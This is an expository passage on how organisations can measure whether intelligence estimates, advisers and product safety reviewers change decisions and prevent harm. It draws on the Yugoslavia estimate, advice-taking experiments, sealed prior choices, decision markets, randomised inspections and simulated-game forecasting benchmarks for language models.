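According to Riehle, by 1955 the CIA was compiling quarterly lists of the estimates that had contributed to American security policy. One list included a July 1958 estimate of how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war in the Far East. The list credits the estimate with contributing to the government's basic security policy, but that policy is dated May 1958, two months before the estimate. Riehle supposes that the CIA briefed the National Security Council from a draft. Even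 if it did, the list doesn't show whether the briefing changed the policy or only supported what officials had already written.

Even when an estimate came out before the policy paper that cites it, the citation doesn't show that the estimate changed the decision. Officials may cite an estimate for background facts, or to defend a choice they made before reading it. The lists also omit any warning that persuaded an official to drop a plan, because a dropped plan produces no policy paper.

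Agencies also attach feedback forms to their reports, asking readers whether they found the report useful and used it in a decision. Few readers reply, and those who do are usually the most or least satisfied. Surveys can at least show who never saw a report. In a 2015 survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said they had seen anything from the Office of Naval Intelligence. A report can't directly influence someone who never saw it, but seeing it doesn't prove influence. Readers who call a report helpful are guessing what they would have done without it, and people tend to underrate what they have learned.

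Briefers get closer to the decision. They sit with a senior official, note the official's comments and questions, and pass them back to the analysts. Riehle says that officials respond most often when they are dissatisfied, so analysts hear more about the reports that did not matter than about those that did. A briefer can see that an official is paying attention, but the official may be questioning a report closely because they have already decided to reject it.

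### The estimate that foresaw the end of Yugoslavia

In *Unheeded Warning of War*, Treverton and Miles (2015) used interviews and oral histories to find out why officials did not act on the American estimate of October 1990, which predicted Yugoslavia's break-up.

Marten van Heuven, the national intelligence officer who commissioned the estimate, rejected the first draft, which predicted that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through". A new drafter wrote a much more pessimistic version, and no agency dissented. But the analysts expected heavy fighting in Kosovo, which did not break out at the time, and overlooked how central Bosnia would be to the country's collapse. The U.S. State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes their judgement that "a full-scale interrepublic war is unlikely", yet by the following autumn the Serb-dominated federal army was at war in Croatia.

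Treverton and Miles give four reasons why the warning had so little effect. Senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union and preparations for war with Iraq, so a crisis a year away could wait. Some trusted their own expertise on Yugoslavia. The estimate offered no course of action. Officials also saw the country in Cold War terms, in which "self-determination" meant freeing nations from Soviet control, so they were slow to see the danger of encouraging it in Yugoslavia.

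The lack of options is the reason most relevant to safety reviewers. David Gompert, who worked on Europe at the National Security Council, said the estimate confirmed what he already knew but did not give him what he needed, which was a course of action whose consequences "would not be horrible". Van Heuven thought this criticism unfair. He believed that the estimate was not supposed to say what policy to adopt, and that the agencies would probably not have supported it unanimously if it had included options.

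The explanation about expert readers has two conflicting versions. In one, the experts could not accept that the country was finished. In the other, which Robert Gates gave in an oral history, they understood its divisions so well that they saw almost no chance of fixing them. Treverton and Miles cannot settle this, partly because much of their evidence is memory, some of it more than twenty years old. They note that several officials later said the estimate had told them nothing new. By late 1991 everyone had learned as much from the news, but in 1990 some senior officials had dismissed the estimate as overblown.

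If each official had written down a forecast and a preferred policy before and after reading the estimate, researchers could have used the records to tell these explanations apart.

| Before reading | After reading | Why policy stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up unlikely; support unity | Break-up unlikely; support unity | The official did not believe the warning |
| Break-up likely; little we can do | Break-up likely; little we can do | The official already agreed with it |
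| Break-up unlikely; support unity | Break-up likely; support unity | The official believed it but saw no better policy |

The first official needed better evidence or a more trusted messenger. The second needed no warning, though a good option might have helped, and the third needed options.

An adviser who was right but ignored should get full credit for accuracy. The warning still counts as zero in a tally of changed decisions, but that zero should count against the organisation and not lower the adviser's score for skill. Advisers can fairly lose marks for things they control, such as giving a warning too late or failing to name an available action when that is part of their job. Rewarding them for the number of decisions they change would be a mistake, because it would encourage them to concentrate on managers who were already wavering and to drop sound objections that nobody wanted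 to hear.

### Recording a choice before reading the advice

A sealed prior decision is the intended choice a decision maker records before reading the reviewer's advice. For a software release, the manager reads the same file as the reviewer, then records a choice (such as release or hold), the probability of the feared event, and their confidence in the choice. The system locks this entry before showing the advice. After reading it, the manager answers the same questions again and explains any change.

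Psychologists have long used this sequence to study advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction and explanation, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating. The researchers checked that participants had read the explanation by asking them to pick out the features it highlighted. A company could do the same by asking the manager to state the reviewer's main objection before making the second entry.

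Recording confidence shows changes of mind that a yes-or-no choice would miss. A manager who goes from 95 to 55 per cent sure that a release is right still releases it, but one more bad test result might now be enough to stop it.

Confidence may also help to explain why some people resist advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used photographs to estimate the probability that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI system. A participant who was 50 points more confident in their own judgement, on a scale of 0 to 100, typically gave the AI about 14 percentage points less weight. This is a correlation, so confidence may not be the cause. Even so, a reviewer who advises very confident managers may appear less influential than a colleague whose managers are unsure, even if the two reviewers' advice is equally good.

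### How far people move

When the manager's answer is a number, researchers measure the effect of advice by how far the manager moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In the log entry about automatic payments, the manager put the risk of double payments at 4 per cent and the reviewer put it at 12. If the manager moves to 6 per cent after reading the advice, the weight is (6 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.25.

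That may not be enough to change the decision. At the costs in that example, starting with 2,000 customers is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 4 percentage points. The manager first expected a cut of 2 points, and the reviewer expected 9. If the manager moves 25% of the way towards the reviewer's figure, the expected cut is 3.75 points and the full release still looks better. If the manager moves 30% of the way, it is 4.1 points and starting with 2,000 customers looks better. A small difference in persuasion can therefore change the decision, while a larger one may not if the estimate stays on the same side of 4 points.

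In experiments, people usually move a little less than halfway from their first estimate toward the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. But a second method, which gives more influence to cases where the first estimate and the advice were far apart, produced a weight of 0.55 for the human expert's advice.

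The formula is unstable when the two people nearly agree. If the manager says 4 per cent, the reviewer says 5 and the manager then moves to 6, the weight is 2. If they agree exactly, the formula divides by zero, although the agreement may have made the manager much more confident. The researchers left out cases with gaps below five units and limited every weight to between 0 and 1. A safety team should be careful about leaving out small gaps, because the difference between estimates of 1 and 4 per cent can matter a great deal when the threshold for holding a release is 3.

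The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people more often rejected the advice outright, and they seldom adopted it fully. Suppose one manager always moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, while another fully adopts two warnings in five and ignores the rest. Both give the advice an average weight of 0.4, but the second manager's decisions will change more often if most warnings change a decision only when given a weight above 0.4.

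A manager can give a reviewer's advice too much weight. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best estimate is the average of their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A manager with better information than the reviewer should give it less. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people respond only weakly to how informative an algorithm's forecast is, so a high weight is poor evidence that the advice was worth following that closely.

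Before-and-after records have another weakness, because people sometimes change their minds just from getting a second look. Choi and colleagues' own experiment deals with this. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise the portfolio. One recommendation was much riskier than the other. A second look alone should have affected both groups similarly, so the difference between their final portfolios shows the effect of the advice.

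That difference was about 37 per cent of the gap between the two recommendations. About 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice, typically by about half the suggested amount. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return for the risk involved.

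A company can't randomly give managers false safety advice, but it could ask them to reconsider their initial decision before they see the real advice, and record both answers. If managers often switch from release to hold at this stage, comparing their initial and final decisions would overstate the reviewer's effect.

### Five changed decisions

In the example of 200 proposed releases, the developer held back 12 after the reviewer objected. Suppose the managers had sealed a choice each time, and in 7 of those 12 cases had already chosen to hold.

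| Sealed choice | Reviewer's advice | Final decision | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No objection | Released | 180 |
| Release | Objection | Released | 8 |
| Hold | Objection | Held back | 7 |
| Release | Objection | Held back | 5 |

The review changed 5 decisions out of 200, or 2.5 per cent. Without the sealed choices, the reviewer might have claimed credit for all 12 held releases, or the managers might have remembered wanting to hold every one and given the reviewer no credit.

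The table also shows why agreement is a bad measure of influence. The final decision matched the advice in 192 of the 200 cases, or 96 per cent, but in 187 of those the manager had already made the same choice. The manager and reviewer disagreed in the other 13 cases, and the reviewer prevailed in 5 of them, or 38 per cent. With so few disagreements, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 14 to 68 per cent, so the company can't yet tell whether managers rarely or usually change their minds when a reviewer disagrees.

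Managers must seal their choices for every proposal, including those the reviewer passes. A reviewer's reassurance could lead a manager to approve a release they had intended to hold, which would also be a changed decision, and possibly a dangerous one. The table has no such cases, but a log of objections alone would miss them. The sealed choices cannot show whether the five changes were improvements.

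The sealed choices also help to interpret public records. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on many difficult decisions about medicines, but does not have to follow their votes. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross reported in 2019 that the agency departed from about 22 per cent of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three quarters of those cases, it was more restrictive than the committee.

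These departures show that the agency does not simply obey its advisers, but the 78 per cent agreement does not measure their influence. Suppose the agency followed 78 recommendations out of 100. If it already agreed with 70 of those 78 before hearing the advice, the committees changed 8 decisions. If it already agreed with only 50 of them, the committees changed 28. Agency staff publish briefing papers before the meetings, which can hint at their initial view. But staff write these papers for the committee and do not always say what they would decide, so the papers are a poor substitute for a sealed choice.

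### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001.

In the first study, each participant sat at a table with three other people, separated by partitions, and used a computer to discuss compensation for an injury. The researchers had written all the messages participants received. Everyone initially favoured a low award. In some groups, one person appeared to argue sincerely for a high award. In others, someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate made the same arguments. Participants who faced sincere dissent then considered both sides of the case, while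 those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position.

The second experiment tested whether the devil's advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed identical objections in every version. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, opposed to the assigned argument, or known to match it. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. Even an advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect.

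Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't change that person's mind. Her results are a reason to doubt that a compulsory counter-argument will make managers think harder. But she had been sceptical of devil's advocates for years before the experiments. The experiments also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so they can't show whether a company would have made a different decision.

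Other evidence is more favorable to assigned critics. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews, including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, showing that devil's advocacy and similar techniques raise the quality of group decisions. They caution that the benefit might come from the structure these techniques give a discussion. In a study of 25 groups, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer than dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a rival plan.

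These findings can all be true, because an assigned critic may be better than no critic, and a sincere one better still. Sincerity should matter less when a red team can demonstrate a fault. A manager who watches testers break into a payment system has good reason to fix it, whatever the testers believe about the launch.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested how sincere dissent affects a group's decision. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best on the full information, with seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which C had three good and three bad attributes and every other candidate had four good and two bad. Most students therefore started with the wrong preference, and a group could reliably identify C only by combining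 what its members knew.

| Group before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned more of the available information. One group that started in agreement exchanged preferences and chose its candidate without discussing any facts.

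The increase from 7 to 26 per cent comes from small numbers and is only just statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that their design tests the idea better. Assignment was also not fully random, because researchers could put a supporter of C only in groups where someone had already chosen C. The result still matters for measuring influence because it suggests that a dissenter can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong.

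Suppose a manager plans to release a product to everyone, and the reviewer recommends cancelling it. In the argument that follows, an engineer mentions a fault that nobody else knew about, and the manager delays the launch by a week to fix it. The manager has not followed the advice, so a count of accepted recommendations would miss the reviewer's effect. Comparing the final decision with the sealed choice would reveal the change. Counting every change and asking what caused it is therefore better than counting only the changes that match the advice.

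The effect of advice is easy to overstate. Nemeth describes how the Catholic Church invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint, then judged his argument irrelevant. She suspects that his criticism still led to better scrutiny of the evidence. That may be true, but it is only a guess without a record of how officials saw the case before and after hearing him.

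### Influence that a sealed choice misses

The sealed choice measures what changes when a manager reads the advice, but much of a reviewer's effect may come earlier, because teams repair faults when they know a review is coming. Suppose engineers, expecting a review, fix a serious fault in each of ten products before handing over their files. The manager then sees ten safer products and seals a decision to release each one, so the reviewer gets no credit for the repairs.

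A company could estimate this effect on low-risk products by randomly choosing some teams and telling them at the start that nobody will review their release. It would then compare the number of faults that customers report in the exempt and reviewed products over the first three months. The exempt products would also miss the review itself, so the company would have to subtract the faults that reviewers caught in the other products from the difference. It should not try this where a single fault could seriously hurt someone.

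Expecting a review can also make the reviewer look too influential. A manager who relies on the reviewer to catch problems may seal a careless "release", then change it after reading the objection. Without a reviewer, the manager might have read the file properly and held the release anyway. The count of five changed decisions could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what the company would lose by abolishing the review.

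Some advice affects a later decision. A manager may override a warning in March but remember it when a similar product arrives in September. The manager's sealed choice in September will then already be to hold, so the September review will appear to change nothing. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call learning "a neglected advantage of advice taking". A company could look for this learning by comparing each manager's sealed forecasts over time to see whether they move closer to the reviewer's. It could also ask managers to name any earlier advice that influenced a sealed choice, though their memories will be imperfect.

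Advice can also have an effect through people other than the decision-maker. Van Heuven believed that working-level staff in the State Department's European bureau supported the Yugoslavia estimate even though their superiors dismissed it. In a company, an engineer may read an overridden objection and quietly add a safeguard. Records linking repairs to the objections that prompted them would capture some of this influence, provided that engineers make the links at the time.

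Finally, managers can misstate their sealed choice to look good. A manager who wants to look cautious can always write "hold", then release the product after reading that the reviewer has no objection. Managers can also write "release" when a hold is already certain, so that they seem open to advice. Some may have heard the reviewer's opinion informally before sealing their choice, so they should record on the form what they already know of it.

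The company could discourage this by sometimes acting on the sealed choice. For a random one in twenty low-risk proposals, it would carry out that choice without showing the manager any advice. Managers would not know in advance which proposals these were, so writing something they did not mean could delay a product they wanted to launch. A reviewer would still read each file and could step in if they found a serious danger. The company can't safely do this with its riskiest releases, where managers also have the most reason to write what they think others want to read.

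## Estimating what would have happened under the other decision

In the example of 200 proposed releases, the reviewer changed five decisions from release to hold. Whether those changes did any good depends on how the five products would have affected customers if they had been released.

When managers hold a release, nobody sees what it would have done. The more closely managers follow the reviewer's advice, the more of these results are missing. If they hold everything that the reviewer rates above 10 per cent, a reviewer who writes 60 per cent instead of an honest 15 faces no penalty, because neither forecast can be checked against an outcome. The log could still look well calibrated, since it would contain results only for the low forecasts.

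A later launch rarely shows what would have happened without the hold. If engineers repair the product in the meantime, the launch shows only how the repaired version performs. They can learn part of what the original version would have done by continuing to test it. For example, a company that held back automatic payments could run the feature on a copy of last year's invoices and count the double payments. That would show how often the fault occurs, but not how quickly customers or their banks would have noticed it.

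People who argue about history usually have no such test. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock describes counterfactual history as "imaginary control groups" that people construct when they have little data. American conservatives said that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War, and liberals replied that the Soviet economy was crumbling anyway. They disagreed about what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which neither side could observe.

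### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Self-negating warnings are especially hard to judge. The Estonian general Martin Herem told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job, by which he meant both raising false alarms and saying nothing before a war. Riehle gives a less dramatic example from counterintelligence, in which an analyst points out a threat from foreign spies and the government tightens its security. This makes the country less vulnerable, so the forecast may look wrong.

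When an army mobilises in response to an alarm and no attack follows, the quiet border is weaker evidence against the alarm than it may seem. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that the enemy intended to attack, and that mobilising deters four out of five planned attacks. If the army mobilises and nothing happens, the chance that the enemy had intended to attack falls only to about 26 per cent, because deterrence and peaceful intentions would both produce a quiet border. If the army had stayed in barracks and nothing had happened, the quiet would be much stronger evidence against the alarm.

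A chief who raises false alarms every month can defend them with the same arithmetic, so a quiet month alone doesn't prove that a warning worked. A warning should therefore list signs that would appear even if people acted on it, such as fuel and field hospitals moving towards the border before the mobilisation. A safety reviewer can do the same by naming the fault expected to cause the harm, so that engineers can look for it in the withheld product.

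The chief should also give two forecasts, a 30 per cent chance of an attack if the army does nothing and a 6 per cent chance if it mobilises. After a mobilisation, only the 6 per cent forecast applies, and the absence of an attack is evidence for it.

### What the five holds were worth

Suppose a serious incident costs the developer $10 million and holding back a release costs $1 million. The five holds that resulted from the review then cost $5 million. Managers had already chosen the other seven holds, so the reviewer gets neither credit nor blame for them. The savings from the five holds depend on how risky the products were.

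| Assumed risk of an incident in the five held products | Expected incidents avoided | Loss avoided | Value after the cost of the holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in releases that drew no objection | 0.08 | $0.8 million | −$4.2 million |
| 10% | 0.5 | $5 million | $0 |
| 25%, as in releases where managers overrode an objection | 1.25 | $12.5 million | +$7.5 million |

The break-even risk, the cost of a hold divided by the cost of an incident, is 10 per cent before counting the cost of the review. If reviewing 200 proposals costs $2 million, the five holds have to save $7 million in total, and the break-even risk rises to 14 per cent.

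The range is wide because neither rate necessarily applies to the five products. The 1.7 per cent rate comes from products the reviewer thought safe. Applying it to the five assumes that the reviewer's objections were unrelated to risk, which is hard to reconcile with the much higher incident rate among the overridden cases.

The 25 per cent could be too low or too high, because managers did not override objections at random. Their written reasons would help show which. A product they held because of a demonstrated fault was probably more dangerous than one they agreed to hold because it had few users.

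Even if the held products were just like the overridden ones, the 25 per cent incident rate is uncertain because it comes from only eight cases. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 65 per cent, which corresponds to anything from a loss of about $3.4 million to a gain of about $27.5 million. Without any assumption about the five held products, the company knows only that the result of the holds was somewhere between a loss of $5 million, if none of the products would have caused an incident, and a gain of $45 million, if all of them would have.

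Advice is much easier to value when managers ignored it, because the unknown is what would have happened under a hold, and a product that is held back cannot harm users. The eight overridden products went on sale, and two caused serious incidents that cost $20 million. Holding all eight would have cost $8 million, so following the reviewer would have saved $12 million. The company may therefore have better evidence of what it lost by ignoring the reviewer than of what it gained when it followed the advice.

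The cost of a hold is also an estimate, because it includes sales that never took place. The managers who wanted to launch often estimate those lost sales. An assessor should ask for the cost estimate before the decision is made, as with the forecasts of harm.

### Forecasts for the option nobody took

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if the company makes a particular decision. The log entry about automatic payments contained two such forecasts, 12 per cent for a full release and 3 per cent for a staged one. The decision depended on the 9-point difference between them, which no single release can test.

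Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson has long advocated, use betting to produce such forecasts. Traders might buy a contract that pays $100 if a release causes an incident. If the company decides not to release, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. A price of $12 suggests a 12 per cent risk if the release goes ahead. A second contract covers the alternative, and managers compare the two prices.

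However, the decision to release a product carries information about its risk. Suppose 80 per cent of proposed products are sound and have a 2 per cent risk of an incident, while the other 20 per cent have a hidden flaw and a 30 per cent risk. If the company released everything, 7.6 per cent of products would cause an incident. But managers run a private final test that stops three quarters of the flawed products. Among the products they release, the rate is 3.6 per cent, and well-informed traders will set their prices accordingly. If a manager takes 3.6 per cent as the risk of releasing any product and skips the final test to save time, the incident rate will be 7.6 per cent.

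*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives the standard notation for this distinction. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be true, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability when someone makes X true. The market price in the example is P(incident | release), but a manager deciding whether to release needs P(incident | do(release)).

Rewarding forecasters only for improving the forecast of the option taken can also make them dishonest. Suppose managers will pick whichever plan has the lower forecast risk, and the current forecasts are 5 per cent for a full release and 10 per cent for a staged one. An expert knows that the true risk is 20 per cent for the full release and 10 per cent for the staged one. If she reports 20 per cent for the full release, managers choose the staged one, and she earns nothing because its forecast was already right. If she reports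 9 per cent instead, managers still choose the full release. She then earns a reward because her figure improves the expected squared error by 0.0104, even though her report led managers to choose the more dangerous plan.

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows that choosing at random can fix this. Every option must have some probability of being chosen, and the reward for a forecast about it must be divided by that probability. A company could decide one proposal in 20 by lottery, with equal chances of a full or a staged release, and reward forecasts only in those cases. Each plan then has a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen by lottery, so the company multiplies the reward by 40. The expert now expects a reward of 0.0225 for reporting 20 per cent and still only 0.0104 for reporting 9 per cent, because her forecast no longer affects which plan gets scored.

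The lottery also prevents managers' private knowledge of a product from affecting whether it is released. Forecasters must make their forecasts without knowing the result of the draw, and managers must obey it. If managers quietly cancel the results they think are worst, their private knowledge will affect the releases again.

### What it costs to decide by chance

The developer in the example would learn very little from a lottery over all proposals. Selecting one in 20 of the 200 proposals would give 10, and about 5 of those would go on sale. At the usual incident rate of 2.7 per cent, those 5 would probably produce no incidents.

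The developer would learn more from a lottery restricted to the disputed proposals, where the manager wants to release and the reviewer objects, but there were only 13 of these. It would need about 40 random releases to distinguish a true risk of 25 per cent from the break-even 10 per cent with reasonable reliability. With a fair coin, that means 80 disputes, or more than 1,200 proposals. If the reviewer was right that the risk is 25 per cent, the 40 releases would cause about 10 serious incidents and cost $100 million, while holding all 40 would cost $40 million. The developer would therefore lose $60 million by running the lottery instead of following the reviewer's advice.

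Deciding by coin toss costs much less when the decision is close. If the best estimate of the risk is 12 per cent, a release has an expected loss of $1.2 million and a hold costs $1 million, so a coin toss costs only $100,000 more on average than making the better choice. At a risk of 40 per cent, it costs $1.5 million more. A company could therefore use chance to settle only the close calls, though it would learn little about the cases where the reviewer was most alarmed.

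Money is also the wrong measure if the incident would injure people. Customers don't expect a seller to decide at random whether to act on a warning that a product might hurt them. For serious hazards, the company should randomize only among choices that are all acceptably safe, such as whether a staged release lasts two weeks or four. It can also add a second review to randomly chosen releases while keeping the ordinary safeguards on all of them.

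### Randomising the inspection

Randomly choosing which cases get a review directly measures the value of having the reviewer. The unreviewed cases show the average result without review, so nobody has to work out what would have happened in any particular case. The comparison also includes repairs and other effects that a count of changed decisions would miss.

The best-known safety experiment of this kind used inspections that California's workplace safety agency assigned at random to some workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. They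 found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

This is unusually good evidence that a safety review can prevent harm. But these inspectors could impose fines, whereas many safety reviewers can only advise. The uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might visit, so the comparison leaves out the effect of any precautions they took. It measures only the effect of one more inspection, and abolishing the whole system could do more harm than the 9.4 per cent suggests.

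Workplace injuries are common enough that a modest effect can be detected with 818 workplaces, but serious product incidents are too rare for a sample of that size. If reviews cut the developer's 2.7 per cent incident rate by a tenth, an experiment would need more than 50,000 releases in each group to detect the difference reliably. A company would have to count smaller, more frequent faults instead.

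An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how to make reviewers honest. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to keep the plant happy. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

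The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements indicated that 59 per cent did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

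The plants then reduced their pollution, so the experiment traced the effect from better reviewing to a better outcome. It can't fully separate the effects of the package's parts, and random assignment might have done much less without the repeat measurements. Checking was also fairly easy because a second inspector could sample the same chimney, whereas no such simple measurement can check a reviewer's estimate of a 12 per cent risk. Still, the Gujarat audits are a strong reason to look at who selects and pays a reviewer before drawing conclusions from a long run of favourable reports.

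### Strict and lenient reviewers

Organisations often create a useful experiment by accident when they assign each proposal to the next reviewer on a rota. Whether a proposal reaches a strict or a lenient reviewer is then a matter of chance. The two groups of proposals should be about equally dangerous before review, so a difference in later incidents probably comes from the reviewers.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 proposals this way, and managers always follow their advice.

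| Reviewer | Proposals held back | Proposals released | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 950 | 32 |
| Strict | 200 | 800 | 14 |

The strict reviewer held back 150 more products than the lenient one, and 18 fewer incidents followed. Dividing 18 by 150 gives an average risk of 12 per cent for the products that only the strict reviewer would have stopped. The lenient reviewer let similar products go on sale, so we can estimate what would have happened if these had been sold too. The break-even risk was 10 per cent, so the extra strictness was just about worthwhile.

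The 12 per cent estimate is still rough, even with 2,000 proposals, because there were so few incidents. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 21 per cent. The estimate also excludes products that both reviewers would have held back, because none of those went on sale.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions. First, the rota must be random, which it isn't if managers can wait for the lenient reviewer. Second, the strict reviewer must hold every product that the lenient one would hold. Third, the reviewers' effects on incidents must differ only because of which products they hold. If the strict reviewer also gets engineers to repair products that go ahead, dividing by the number of holds overstates the effect of each hold. Comparing 32 incidents with 14 would still be a fair measure of the two reviewers' overall effect.

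*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used differences between judges to deal with a similar gap. The researchers could see whether released defendants later failed to appear in court, but not what jailed defendants would have done. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, and had an algorithm hypothetically jail the riskiest of them until the share still free matched that of a stricter judge. Because all of these defendants had in fact been released, every outcome the comparison needed was on record. A wider simulation suggested that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

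A developer could test a new safety rule in the same way. The developer would apply the rule to products that its most lenient reviewer had passed, count the incidents the rule would have prevented, and compare that with how many incidents stricter reviewers prevented with the same number of holds. It would not have to put any product on sale just for the study. However, the method requires several reviewers who handle similar cases and apply noticeably different standards.

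### Rerunning simulated worlds

IARPA's FOCUS programme tested counterfactual judgement on simulations. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, its starting point was that little evidence showed people usually draw the right lessons from past failures.

FOCUS had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes a pandemic simulator that researchers ran many times, sometimes with schools closed and sometimes with them open, so they knew how much difference closing schools made. The programme also used the strategy game Civilization V. Tetlock, who took part, says the game resembles real history in important ways, because it is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance matters. But players who know a lot about real countries have to be careful,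 because the game follows its own rules.

IARPA later wrote that FOCUS had helped analysts correctly answer questions about how history would have differed if someone had acted differently, but its summary gives no figures to support this. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about an IARPA-funded competition that was probably part of the same programme. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 "what if" questions about simulated games. Each person listed at least five causes of the outcome, noted how strongly each one influenced it, made a forecast, discussed it with the team and revised it.

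The best way to combine a team's answers was to include each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones. This lowered the error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what actually happened in the games raised the error score by 0.0019. That hints that knowing the history and judging its alternatives may be different skills, but these differences in error are tiny. Widmer and colleagues do not report the teams' overall error, so we can't tell whether the teams were any good at counterfactuals.

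ForecastBench-Sim runs the same kind of test on language models. The version that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing and continue play in the altered copy, so each branch has a true answer. Their trials either turned one civilisation into a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

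Nine models made forecasts with and without being told of the change, and the researchers scored both sets against what happened in the altered game. Knowing about the change improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models therefore made some good use of the information. But these gains come from the altered game alone, so they don't measure how well a model predicted the difference between the altered game and the original.

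A check for the effect of wording is harder to interpret. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 an "if" clause that changed nothing, its Brier score changed only from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model's response was accurate.

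The researchers call these trials demonstrations and warn that skill in the game may not carry over to adaptive, human-like opponents, because the game's worlds are simplified and its computer-controlled players follow fixed rules. They also asked ten people ordinary forecasting questions, with no imposed change. The group's average forecast scored 0.154 (lower is better), no better than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

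The June version also played each future only once, so two copies of a game could differ because of luck as well as the change someone made. The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays the same starting point 1,000 times with different random numbers, and takes the share of replays in which an event occurs as its probability. Even with a perfect simulator, the answer to "what would have happened?" is usually a range of outcomes with a probability for each, rather than the single outcome people often assume when they talk about missed chances.

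The clearest test of an imposed change used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. AI models read a report on the first 20 days and predicted new infections by day 40 or 60, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. The average error was about three times as large for the smallest campaign as for the biggest. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from a few textbook equations that used the same report. Where a good model of the process already exists, an assessor should therefore use it before asking a person or an AI model to imagine the alternative.

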